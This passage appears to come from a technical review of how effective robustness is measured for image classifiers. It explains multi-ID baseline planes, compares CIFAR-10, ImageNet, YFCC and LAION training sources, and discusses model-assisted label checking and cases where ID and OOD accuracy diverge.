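Checking every label by hand is worthwhile when other researchers will reuse the test set, or when a conclusion depends on a difference of one or two percentage points. The annotators should reject a picture only if the object is absent. If they also reject odd angles or cluttered scenes, the test set will become more like typical ImageNet pictures. For a first comparison of many sources, automatic labels with a checked sample are probably enough.

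Recent work uses multimodal language models, which accept both pictures and text, to check labels more cheaply. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, had the open model Qwen3-VL list the objects in pictures from two datasets that people had already labelled. They estimate that this can cost as little as a thousandth as much as human labelling, mostly for computing time, and reaches about 50% to 80% of human quality.

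Their method, TagLLM, first has the model pick candidate objects from a list and then asks a yes-or-no question about each one. Before the second step, another language model clarifies ambiguous names by adding the broader category (an apple is a type of fruit), listing similar-looking classes that the name does not refer to, and replacing the name with a more precise description. With the larger of two Qwen3-VL models, 87.8% of the labels agreed with the human labels on COCO, a dataset of 80 mostly common objects, and 67.6% agreed on Objects365, which has many rarer and vaguer classes. For certain Objects365 classes, a classifier trained on the model's labels did better than one trained on the human labels, so some of the disagreements are human mistakes.

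An error rate near a third would be far too high for a test set, but the model's task is easier with caption matching, where the caption already supplies a candidate label and the model only has to confirm it. It matters little if the model rejects some correct pictures, since 50 per class are enough. To catch the remaining errors, people could check only the doubtful pictures, using the approach in *ACT as Human* (2025), which has a second model estimate the probability that the first model's label is wrong. *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal models, has a model search each picture for objects from a fixed vocabulary that the existing labels missed. The same step could find pictures in a web test set that show two ImageNet classes.

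A model that checks pictures can also distort the test set, because it will tend to reject pictures it cannot recognise. Many multimodal models process pictures with a component trained much like CLIP, so the remaining pictures may be easier for CLIP models than for ordinary classifiers. Xie and colleagues also tested only natural images, so it is unclear how well their method would label LAION's drawings. It would be safer for people to check a sample of the rejected pictures before any are removed. If most of the sample shows the right object, the model is filtering by difficulty, and the original caption-matched set is the better choice.

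## Training the comparison models and fitting the baseline

With a labelled test set for each training source, we can measure two ID accuracies for every model. To fit how the two together predict OOD accuracy, we need many models of different quality, including some that do much better on one ID test set than on the other. Otherwise the fit cannot separate the contributions of the two test sets.

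### The pool of models

Shi and colleagues built a separate pool of models for each comparison. Their ImageNet classifiers were ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers, plus three downloaded vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. Their CLIP models used a ResNet-50 or a ResNet-101 to encode the pictures.

To get weak models as well as strong ones, the researchers also trained on random subsets of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each source. The 5% subset has about 64,000 images for ImageNet or 750,000 pairs for YFCC. If every run makes the same number of passes over its data, the six subset runs and the full run together take about as much compute as two and a half full runs. The researchers discarded CLIP models that scored below 5% on ImageNet.

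They then trained models on mixtures, combining a random fraction λ of one dataset with a fraction 1 − λ of the other. They used λ values of 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for ImageNet with YFCC or LAION, and seven values between 0.001 and 0.995 for CIFAR-10 with ImageNet. Because the datasets differ greatly in size, a λ of 0.5 gives an uneven mixture. Half of ImageNet is 0.64 million pictures and half of YFCC-15M is 7.5 million, so ImageNet supplies only about 8% of the mixture.

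| Comparison | ImageNet models | Models from the other source | Mixed-data models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | 89 | 21 | 38 | 148 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | 36 | 13 | 54 | 103 |
| ImageNet and LAION | 37 | 14 | 56 | 107 |

Each model counts equally in the fit, so the baseline depends on which models are in the pool. In the YFCC and LAION pools, slightly more than half of the models are mixtures.

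### Fitting a plane

When Shi and colleagues plotted OOD accuracy against both ID accuracies on the logit scale, the models lay close to a plane. They therefore extended the single-ID baseline with a second term:

baseline(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b).

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets. The weight w_x is the amount by which the predicted OOD logit rises when logit(x) rises by 1 and y stays the same, and w_y does the same for y. The constant b sets the height of the plane. Ordinary least squares chooses the three numbers that minimise the sum, over all models in the pool, of the squared differences between actual and predicted OOD logits. Multi-ID effective robustness is again the residual in percentage points:

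multi-ID effective robustness = OOD accuracy − baseline(x, y).

In the earlier example, model A scored 70% on test set X and 40% on Y, model B scored the reverse, and both scored 48% on the OOD set. Suppose the fit gives w_x = w_y = 0.5 and b = −0.3. The logits of 70% and 40% are 0.85 and −0.41, so their average is 0.22 for both models. Subtracting 0.3 gives −0.08, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 48%, the same as both models' OOD accuracy. Neither model therefore has any effective robustness, whereas with a single test set one model led by 29.8 points, and which one led depended on the test set chosen.

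R² and the mean absolute error (MAE) measure how well a baseline fits. R² is 0 if the baseline does no better than always predicting the pool's average, and the MAE is the average size of the error in percentage points. R² can be high even when the MAE is large, because training on 5% to 100% of the data spreads the models over a wide range of accuracies. For CIFAR-10.2, a line based on CIFAR-10 accuracy alone has an R² of 0.981 but misses by 2.22 points on average, which is as large as many of the robustness gains in dispute.

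Adding a second predictor can never lower R² on the models used in the fit, but with about 100 models, a useless predictor would remove only about 1% of the unexplained variation on average.

### Why the pool needs mixtures

Without models trained on mixtures, a pool contains two groups. If each group follows a straight line in the three-dimensional plot and the two lines are parallel, one plane contains both. The fit would then be perfect even if one group had far higher OOD accuracy than its ID accuracies suggested. Models trained on mixtures tend to fall between the two lines, so they help test whether the surface is flat.

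Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting the plane without the mixtures and then predicting the mixtures' OOD accuracy. The table compares the MAE for these models when the fit excluded them with the MAE when it included them.

| OOD test set | ImageNet+YFCC models, left out | ImageNet+YFCC models, included | ImageNet+LAION models, left out | ImageNet+LAION models, included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
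| ImageNet-V2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.62 | 2.03 |
| ObjectNet | 1.73 | 0.95 | 2.91 | 1.47 |

They describe the difference as not large, which is fair for ImageNet-V2, but on ObjectNet leaving the mixtures out of the fit roughly doubles the error. Some increase is expected because least squares adapts the plane to whichever models it includes. The errors for the left-out models are the better test, because those models had no influence on the plane. The error of about half a point on ImageNet-V2 strongly supports a plane, but with an error of nearly 3 points on ObjectNet, the plane through the ImageNet and LAION models is too imprecise to settle questions about differences of 1 or 2 points.

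The residuals on ObjectNet also differ between single-source models and mixtures. With the mixtures included, the ImageNet models average 0.74 points above the plane and the YFCC models 1.27 points above it, while the mixtures average 0.60 points below. In the LAION pool the figures are +1.14, +1.77 and −1.01. A surface that dips between the two sources would produce this pattern, so a flat plane probably slightly overstates the effective robustness of single-source models on ObjectNet.

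### Averages that come out near zero by construction

Because the baseline includes the constant b, least-squares residuals always sum to zero on the logit scale over the fitted pool. In percentage points the sum is only roughly zero, since the same logit residual corresponds to about five times as many points at 50% accuracy as at 95%. The average of the three ObjectNet group averages, weighted by the number of models in each group, is +0.1 points in both pools. A pool-wide average near zero is therefore expected however robust the models are, and if one group averages well above zero, another must average below it.

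The average for a single group is also less informative than it looks. Least squares leaves the residuals uncorrelated with logit(x) and logit(y), and so with the difference between them. That difference is large for ImageNet models, which have an advantage on ImageNet, and smaller or negative for YFCC models, so it nearly identifies a model's training source. If it took one value for all ImageNet models and another for all YFCC models, and the pool contained no mixtures, the residuals of both groups would average exactly zero on the logit scale, whatever the models' OOD accuracy.

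This can hide a real difference. Suppose model B in the example scores 58% on the OOD set and model A still scores 48%. With equal weights, B would have an effective robustness of +10 points. But fitting can give w_x = 0.34, w_y = 0.66 and b = −0.1, which predicts 48% for A and 58% for B. Both residuals are zero again, and the fit accounts for B's advantage by weighting accuracy on B's own source about twice as heavily as accuracy on A's.

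This case is extreme because two models cannot determine three numbers, but a pool with two tight groups behaves similarly. Adding models trained on mixtures of the two sources helps only partly. If the benefit of web data grows steadily with its share of the training set, these models will lie on the same tilted plane and the weights will still absorb the benefit. A multi-ID score near zero means that the two ID accuracies account for a model's OOD accuracy, not that the two training sources are equally useful for shifted data. Researchers should therefore report the weights along with the residuals. The cleanest check would compare models from different sources that match on both ID accuracies, although the home advantage makes such pairs rare.

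### Which models the single-ID line describes

Taori and colleagues fitted their line only to standard ImageNet models. Shi and colleagues fitted their baselines, including the single-ID line they compare with the plane, to the whole pool of models so that the baseline would not favour models trained on one source.

The group averages are consistent with this. A line fitted to the ImageNet models alone would give them an average near zero, but the pooled line runs between the groups, so their single-ID average over the four OOD sets is −1.57 points in the YFCC pool and −5.05 in the LAION pool. The LAION models' single-ID average of +5.96 therefore understates their 11-point lead over the ImageNet models. It is also not directly comparable with figures from papers that fit their line to ImageNet models only.

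Part of the plane's improvement in R² over the line also comes from pooling, because one line cannot fit well two groups of models that follow different trends. On ImageNet-R, the pooled line has an R² of only 0.216 for the LAION pool. A line fitted only to ImageNet-trained models would fit them much better, but it would still be biased in favour of web-trained models.

### Unstable weights and extrapolation

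A model that is good on ImageNet is usually good on YFCC pictures too, and if the two accuracies move almost in step, the data barely determine the separate weights. Suppose that a pool contains only ImageNet models, that each model's YFCC logit is exactly 1 lower than its ImageNet logit, and that its OOD logit is 1.1 lower. These three planes then fit all the models perfectly, yet they disagree completely about a web-trained model with 40% accuracy on ImageNet and 70% on YFCC:

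| w_x (ImageNet) | w_y (YFCC) | b | Predicted OOD accuracy of the web-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.1 | 18% |
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 | 68% |
| 2 | −1 | −2.1 | 2% |

Real accuracies are never perfectly correlated, but the problem grows as the correlation rises. When the correlation between the two predictors is 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, and at 0.99 it is about 7 times as large. Predictions stay accurate for models like those in the pool, because errors in the two weights offset each other, but not for models with an unusual combination of accuracies. This is another reason to train models on both sources and on mixtures.

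Models trained on the same source can also rank differently under single-ID and multi-ID evaluation. Shi and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. For ImageNet models on CIFAR-10.2, with ImageNet as the single ID test set, τ was 0.15. For LAION models on ImageNet-V2, with LAION as the single ID test set, it was −0.49, so the two methods tended to disagree about which model was more robust. The multi-ID residuals in the LAION case vary by only about half a point, so noise may explain much of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues recommend the single-ID measure for models trained on the same data, with the multi-ID measure as a supplement.

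Extrapolation is a risk even when the weights are stable. The CLIP models in the YFCC and LAION pools are ResNets trained on at most 15 million pairs, so a large transformer trained on hundreds of millions of pairs can lie well outside the region the pool covers. The plane still gives a prediction there, but no model in the pool tests it. Taori and colleagues also warned that the baseline for other shifts might depend on more than accuracy, such as a model's architecture.

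Taori and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their line by refitting it to 1,000 random resamples of the models. The same procedure would work for a plane, and the spread of predictions at a new model's two ID accuracies would indicate how far to trust its effective robustness. But many models in a pool share an architecture and much of their training data, so resampling them one by one would understate the uncertainty. Resampling whole families of related models would give a more cautious estimate.

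### When accuracy does not follow a line

Fitting a plane makes sense only if ID and OOD accuracy follow a linear trend among models from the same source. Shi and colleagues restrict their method to distribution shifts where this holds. They suggest requiring a minimum fit quality to use the method, but they do not propose a value.

The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy still appears on newer benchmarks, such as *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers under gradually changing image conditions. Its analysis controls for ID accuracy with a partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of one quantity before comparing two others. In one family of vision transformers, larger models had higher OOD accuracy, but the partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.358. Size therefore brought no OOD gain beyond what came with better ID accuracy.

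There are also exceptions. Miller and colleagues saw no clear trend on tumour images, and the scatter remained even after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line (R² = 0.88), and models trained from scratch followed a different, looser one (R² = 0.54). A single baseline would misjudge at least one of those groups, even though both finished their training on the same photographs.

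The relationship can also be negative. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks with different random starting points and retrained only the last layer on the same tumour images, for one to ten passes over the data. Within most of the networks, versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The pattern became obvious when the researchers added models trained to rely on different features from one another. They also found inverse correlations, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets.

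OOD accuracy can fall as ID accuracy rises when models learn a pattern that helps on ID data but misleads on OOD data, such as a background that goes with one class in the ID data and a different class in the OOD data. A narrow pool of models can hide this trend. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes over the training data and plotted all ten networks together, the falling trend vanished and the points formed a vertical line. Shi and colleagues varied the amount and mixture of training data but reused standard training settings, so their pools might miss a falling trend. Least squares can still fit a falling line, but the baseline then predicts lower OOD accuracy for models with higher ID accuracy, and the residual no longer measures effective robustness in the usual sense.

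Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to destroy the positive trend. In one of their experiments, models learned to classify coloured handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. Stopping training before a model had memorised the noisy labels preserved the positive trend. Web captions are noisy too, but a wrong caption in CLIP training differs from a wrong class label, and the YFCC models did follow a strong linear trend on ImageNet-V2.

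A good overall fit can hide failures on part of a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched OOD sets for examples on which models with higher ID accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of 71,433 images but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of them. Randomly selected subsets kept the positive correlation. The reversal also held for models that were not used to select the images.

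The search is designed to find the worst case, and its success varied by dataset. On PACS, where the OOD pictures are sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had 250 of 3,929 pictures. PACS is the closest of the tested datasets to ImageNet-Sketch, so this result is somewhat reassuring about sketches, though not about ImageNet-Sketch itself.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested how many models a stable correlation requires by adding models until one more changed the correlation by less than 1%. This took 1,010 models for one collection of object photographs and 610 for the tumour images. The pools of Shi and colleagues contain between 103 and 148 models. A tight trend such as the one on ImageNet-V2 needs far fewer models than a loose one, but one could easily check whether the fitted weights change when models are dropped at random.

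*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) provides weaker evidence of another exception. It covers shifts that change the mix of labels from each data source, and measures accuracy on the group of examples where a model does worst. ID accuracy on that group did not correlate strongly with OOD accuracy across five training runs that differed only in random seed. Such runs probably cover a narrow range of ID accuracy, which makes any trend hard to see.

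*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives the conditions under which a shifted test set exposes a model's reliance on misleading patterns, and shows that the linear trend disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading OOD datasets in its audit still show the trend, so it argues that they are unsuitable for testing that kind of robustness. If this is right, the test sets on which a plane fits best are also those least able to detect models that depend on such patterns. Multi-ID effective robustness can still compare models on ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-R, but a score of zero there would be weak evidence of how the models behave when a pattern they learned in training becomes misleading.

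### More than two training sources

The formula extends directly to k sources. Each source gets its own ID test set and its own weight:

baseline(x₁, …, x_k) = expit(w₁ · logit(x₁) + … + w_k · logit(x_k) + b).

This has only k + 1 unknowns, so the regression itself is easy. Shi and colleagues did not try it because a good fit would require training more models. They left the problem of reducing that extra training to later work.

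The counts in their LAION pool give an idea of how much training is needed. The 14 LAION models match two networks trained on seven amounts of data, and the 56 mixtures match the same design repeated for four ratios. Applying that design to six sources, as many as Nguyen and colleagues compared, would require 84 single-source models. Mixing every pair of sources would add 15 × 56 = 840, for a total of 924. Mixing each source only with one common source, such as ImageNet, would reduce the total to 364 but would test the surface less thoroughly between the other sources.

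Other difficulties grow with the number of sources. Every test set must cover the same classes, so each additional web source may reduce the number of classes compared. Two web sources may also be so similar that accuracy on one nearly determines accuracy on the other, which would make their separate weights hard to estimate.

Copies of a model saved at different points in training could replace many of the smaller runs with almost no extra computation, since Miller and colleagues found that models stay on the CIFAR-10 line throughout training. The tumour results show that this does not hold for every shift. Before relying on saved copies, researchers should train a few models on subsets of each source and check that these models and the copies follow the same line.

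## What the corrected measure finds for CIFAR-10, ImageNet, YFCC and LAION models

Shi and colleagues paired ImageNet with CIFAR-10, YFCC and LAION in turn, and for each pair fitted a line and a plane to the same pool of models. Models whose training data did not match the ID test set looked more robust when measured against the line, and the plane removed most of their advantage. The web-trained CLIP models were small for 2023.

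### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

All three OOD sets in this comparison use CIFAR-10's ten classes. Researchers built CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 by repeating CIFAR-10's construction with new pictures from the same source, a large collection of tiny web images. Miller and colleagues note that a standard ResNet still loses 8 to 9 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken pictures from ImageNet.

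The single-ID line predicts OOD accuracy from CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, and the multi-ID plane also uses accuracy on the mapped ImageNet classes. The last three columns give each group's average effective robustness in percentage points, ± the standard deviation across its models.

| OOD test set | Baseline | R² | MAE | CIFAR-10 models | ImageNet models | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | Single-ID | 0.996 | 1.07 | −1.68 ± 0.92 | 1.05 ± 1.27 | 0.02 ± 1.10 |
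| CIFAR-10.1 | Multi-ID | 0.997 | 0.93 | −1.43 ± 0.92 | 0.10 ± 1.12 | 0.19 ± 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Single-ID | 0.981 | 2.22 | −1.65 ± 0.70 | 3.91 ± 2.20 | −0.64 ± 1.79 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | Multi-ID | 0.996 | 0.95 | −0.76 ± 0.77 | 0.56 ± 1.27 | 0.03 ± 1.29 |
| CINIC-10 | Single-ID | 0.978 | 2.41 | −0.96 ± 1.43 | 2.77 ± 1.25 | −0.10 ± 2.81 |
| CINIC-10 | Multi-ID | 0.990 | 1.49 | −0.08 ± 1.52 | −0.52 ± 0.98 | 0.63 ± 2.10 |
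| Average | Single-ID | – | – | −1.43 ± 0.53 | 2.58 ± 1.32 | −0.24 ± 1.58 |
| Average | Multi-ID | – | – | −0.76 ± 0.63 | 0.04 ± 0.67 | 0.28 ± 1.04 |

On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models scored on average 3.91 points higher than the line predicts from their CIFAR-10 accuracy, but 0.56 points higher than the plane predicts. The plane's mean absolute error across the whole pool of models is 0.95 points, which is larger than the ImageNet models' remaining lead.

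The difference between two groups is often more useful than either average, because both averages depend on where the baseline lies. Averaged over the three OOD sets, the ImageNet models lead the CIFAR-10 models by 4.0 points with the line and by 0.8 with the plane. On CIFAR-10.1 the lead shrinks only from 2.7 points to 1.5. That remaining lead is hard to interpret because CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 pictures, so a model's score has a standard error of about 0.7 points at 90% accuracy. Averaging over more models does not remove this error, because all of them are tested on the same pictures.

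CINIC-10 is a questionable OOD set for both groups. Its test split of 90,000 pictures contains the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10's training set (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018, *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*). The other 70,000 come from ImageNet's database and may include pictures on which the ImageNet models trained. Miller and colleagues kept only the ImageNet pictures, but Shi and colleagues do not state which part they used. If they used the whole split, a CIFAR-10 model that had memorised its training pictures and scored 75% on the rest would gain about 2.8 points from those pictures, as much as the differences in the table.

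The published counts of 89 ImageNet models and 38 mixtures also seem to be swapped. With the published counts, the group averages on CIFAR-10.2 imply a single-ID MAE of at least 2.75 points, but the reported MAE is 2.22. Swapping the counts lowers the minimum to 1.62. The reported values of Kendall's τ for the ImageNet models are also possible with 38 models but not with 89. If so, mixtures make up about 60% of the pool and have the most influence on the plane.

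### ImageNet and the web datasets

For the web datasets, the single-ID line predicts OOD accuracy from ImageNet accuracy. The table below shows the YFCC comparison.

| OOD test set | Baseline | R² | MAE | ImageNet models | YFCC models | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Single-ID | 0.990 | 1.44 | −1.23 ± 0.46 | 1.69 ± 1.84 | 0.70 ± 1.75 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Multi-ID | 0.999 | 0.54 | −0.19 ± 0.50 | −0.16 ± 0.57 | 0.13 ± 0.79 |
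| ImageNet-R | Single-ID | 0.879 | 2.55 | −2.80 ± 1.34 | 3.44 ± 3.25 | 1.31 ± 2.75 |
| ImageNet-R | Multi-ID | 0.965 | 1.30 | −0.41 ± 1.83 | 1.07 ± 1.17 | 0.16 ± 1.76 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Single-ID | 0.928 | 1.56 | −1.25 ± 1.90 | 1.90 ± 2.25 | 0.69 ± 1.89 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Multi-ID | 0.945 | 1.31 | 0.14 ± 2.57 | 0.89 ± 1.29 | 0.21 ± 1.52 |
| ObjectNet | Single-ID | 0.903 | 2.60 | −0.99 ± 4.23 | 3.32 ± 2.55 | 0.21 ± 1.98 |
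| ObjectNet | Multi-ID | 0.936 | 1.98 | 0.74 ± 4.14 | 1.27 ± 0.85 | −0.60 ± 1.01 |
| Average | Single-ID | – | – | −1.57 ± 1.20 | 2.59 ± 2.43 | 0.73 ± 1.96 |
| Average | Multi-ID | – | – | 0.07 ± 1.68 | 0.77 ± 0.85 | −0.03 ± 1.06 |

The YFCC models' average lead over the ImageNet models falls from 4.2 points to 0.7. The lead disappears on ImageNet-V2, but 1.5 of the original 6.2 points remain on ImageNet-R. The YFCC models also stay 0.9 to 1.3 points above the plane on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Shi and colleagues conclude that all these models have similar effective robustness. That is a fair description of gaps this small, but the results do not rule out an advantage of about a point for YFCC training.

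The line does much worse in the LAION comparison.

| OOD test set | Baseline | R² | MAE | ImageNet models | LAION models | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Single-ID | 0.992 | 1.33 | −1.21 ± 0.56 | 1.42 ± 1.73 | 0.65 ± 1.43 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Multi-ID | 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.05 ± 0.65 | −0.03 ± 0.57 | 0.07 ± 0.61 |
| ImageNet-R | Single-ID | 0.216 | 9.23 | −9.45 ± 2.79 | 9.48 ± 8.84 | 6.01 ± 8.43 |
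| ImageNet-R | Multi-ID | 0.982 | 1.32 | −0.54 ± 1.90 | −0.65 ± 1.05 | 0.56 ± 1.32 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Single-ID | 0.281 | 7.90 | −7.63 ± 3.40 | 8.71 ± 7.15 | 5.99 ± 7.39 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Multi-ID | 0.937 | 2.10 | −0.72 ± 3.03 | −1.10 ± 1.98 | 1.04 ± 2.46 |
| ObjectNet | Single-ID | 0.849 | 2.88 | −1.90 ± 4.48 | 4.24 ± 2.39 | 0.63 ± 2.20 |
| ObjectNet | Multi-ID | 0.906 | 2.38 | 1.14 ± 4.18 | 1.77 ± 1.20 | −1.01 ± 1.44 |
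| Average | Single-ID | – | – | −5.05 ± 2.21 | 5.96 ± 4.96 | 3.32 ± 4.63 |
| Average | Multi-ID | – | – | −0.02 ± 1.53 | 0.00 ± 0.52 | 0.16 ± 0.65 |

On ImageNet-R, the line leaves 78% of the variation in OOD accuracy unexplained, while the plane leaves 2%. Replacing the line with the plane changes the LAION models' lead in effective robustness over the ImageNet models from 18.9 points to −0.1 on ImageNet-R, and from 16.3 to −0.4 on ImageNet-Sketch.

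Group averages near zero are weak evidence alone, because the plane's weights can absorb a real difference between two training sources, and the paper does not report the weights. The smaller spread within the LAION group is more convincing. Its standard deviation on ImageNet-R falls from 8.84 points to 1.05, so the plane also accounts for most of the differences between individual LAION models. Fitting both groups and the mixtures this closely with a single plane is a substantial result, even allowing for the pooled line's poor fit.

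ImageNet accuracy alone predicts so little on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch that most of the improvement on them must come from LAION accuracy. One reason may be that LAION contains drawings and other renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* found that changing the training data altered CLIP's effective robustness a lot on these two sets but hardly at all on sets of natural photographs.

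*LCA-on-the-Line* found that ImageNet accuracy fails in the same way for its mixed pool of ordinary classifiers and models trained with language. ImageNet accuracy gave an R² of 0.962 on ImageNet-V2, but only 0.273 on ObjectNet, 0.075 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.020 on ImageNet-R. The paper's alternative measure, the severity of a model's mistakes on ImageNet, gave 0.915 on ObjectNet, 0.816 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.779 on ImageNet-R, but only 0.339 on ImageNet-V2. On ObjectNet, it did about as well as the plane did on the LAION pool, without needing a test set from each training source. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different models and scales.

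### What the averages hide

The LAION models' average of 0.00 is the mean of −0.03, −0.65, −1.10 and 1.77 points on the four OOD sets, where the negative and positive values nearly cancel. A model consistently on the plane could have the same average as one well below it on sketches and well above it on ObjectNet.

Averages also hide differences between models in the same group. In the LAION comparison, the ImageNet models lie on average 1.14 points above the plane on ObjectNet, with a standard deviation of 4.18. Models one standard deviation from that average are about 3 points below the plane or 5 points above it. The standard deviation was 4.48 with the line, so using the plane hardly reduces the spread. The ImageNet groups include both ordinary classifiers and CLIP models. One kind may do better than the other on ObjectNet, but the published averages do not separate them.

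In both the YFCC and LAION comparisons, ObjectNet has the lowest R² and the largest MAE of the four OOD sets after the correction. In the LAION comparison, the correction also helps least on ObjectNet, reducing the MAE by only 17%. In the YFCC comparison, it reduces the MAE by 24% on ObjectNet and by 16% on ImageNet-Sketch. Because the fit is weaker on ObjectNet and the surface there shows signs of curvature, a difference of a point or two means little.

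Effective robustness values from different comparisons cannot be compared directly. The ImageNet models' single-ID effective robustness on ImageNet-R is −2.80 points in the YFCC comparison and −9.45 in the LAION comparison. The models are nearly the same, but the pooled lines and the classes differ. For the same reason, the averages do not show whether LAION or YFCC produces more robust models. The LAION models have the higher single-ID average (5.96 points against 2.59) and the YFCC models have the higher multi-ID average (0.77 against 0.00), but the two comparisons use different lines and planes as baselines.

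A model with zero effective robustness can still have high OOD accuracy. *LCA-on-the-Line* lists an ordinary ResNet-50 with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, and a ResNet-50 CLIP model with 57.9% and 56.2%. Suppose that, once accuracy on a test set matching the CLIP model's training data is included, the plane predicts exactly 56.2%. The CLIP model's multi-ID effective robustness would then be zero, but it would still correctly classify about 20 more of every 100 ImageNet-R pictures than the ordinary ResNet-50. Someone choosing a model to recognise paintings should therefore compare accuracies on paintings. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher studying whether a training source improves accuracy on shifted data by more than its effect on ordinary accuracy would suggest.

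Shi and colleagues also applied the planes to downloaded and fine-tuned models that were not in the pools, with less uniform results.

### Ranking models from the same training source

The correction is meant for comparing models trained on different data, but it can also change the ranking of models trained on the same data. For each group of models with the same training data, Shi and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ between the single-ID and multi-ID rankings. The single-ID ranking used the ID test set that matched the group's training data, such as YFCC for YFCC models.

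Kendall's τ compares the rankings one pair of models at a time. If both measures put the same model of a pair ahead, the pair is concordant, and otherwise it is discordant. With n models and no ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2).

The 14 LAION models form 91 pairs. On ImageNet-V2, the two measures rank 23 of these pairs in the same order and 68 in the opposite order, so τ = (23 − 68)/91 = −0.49.

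| Comparison | Models ranked | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | −0.49 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.65 |

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, τ is between 0.67 and 0.96 for the CIFAR-10 models and between 0.15 and 0.49 for the ImageNet models. The two measures therefore usually agree somewhat, but not reliably.

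Noise explains part of the disagreement, because small errors can reorder models that are almost equally robust. For ImageNet models in the LAION comparison, τ rises steadily as the models' robustness varies more, from 0.31 on ImageNet-V2 to 0.97 on ObjectNet. But the LAION models have a negative τ on ImageNet-Sketch too, where their robustness has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so noise is a less likely explanation there.

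Another cause is that the second ID test set can hide real differences in robustness. Suppose models A and B are both trained on ImageNet and both score 75% on it. A scores 50% on a YFCC test set and 50% on the OOD set. B generalizes better to unfamiliar pictures, scoring 60% on YFCC and 54% on the OOD set. A line based on ImageNet accuracy predicts the same OOD accuracy for both, so B's effective robustness is 4 points higher. A plane that gives ImageNet and YFCC accuracy weights of 0.5 each and predicts 50% for A will predict about 55% for B, because B's YFCC accuracy is higher. B's effective robustness is then about a point lower than A's, although B was more accurate on both sets of unfamiliar pictures.

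When models are trained on the same data, the matching ID test set gives them all the same advantage, so a second test set has no mismatch to correct. This supports Shi and colleagues' advice to keep the single-ID measure for such models.

The same problem can affect comparisons between sources, because a YFCC test set contains pictures unlike those ImageNet models were trained on. Shi and colleagues assume that the two ID test sets are closer to each other than to the OOD set. This is plausible when the OOD set consists of sketches, but doubtful for ImageNet-V2, which probably resembles ImageNet more than the YFCC pictures do.

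## Comparing web data sources and data filters

Each plane that Shi and colleagues fitted compares ImageNet with one other dataset, but people who assemble training data for CLIP models usually choose between several web sources or several ways of filtering one large pool. The main studies of these choices used ImageNet as the only ID test set. A dataset can therefore rank high in these studies either because models trained on it handle distribution shift well or only because it is unlike ImageNet.

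### Captions or labels on the same pictures

Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to its training data rather than to language, partly because of their ImageNet-Captions experiment. The CLIP model in that experiment scored 31.5% on ImageNet, and the classifier trained on the same pictures scored 48.7%. That gap is too wide for a direct comparison, but they also trained classifiers on smaller subsets, and two of these have accuracies on either side of the CLIP model's.

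| Test set | Classifier, 30% of pictures | CLIP, all pictures | Classifier, 40% of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 29.3% | 31.5% | 33.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 23.1% | 24.0% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 10.8% | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.6% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| ObjectNet | 6.0% | 9.1% | 7.9% |

Interpolating between the two classifiers estimates how a classifier with 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet would score on the shifted sets. The CLIP model scores 1.0 to 1.4 points below these estimates on the first three sets and 2.2 points above on ObjectNet, so captions give no consistent advantage. Both kinds of model used a ResNet-50 image encoder, but the CLIP models made 32 passes over the data and the classifiers made 90.

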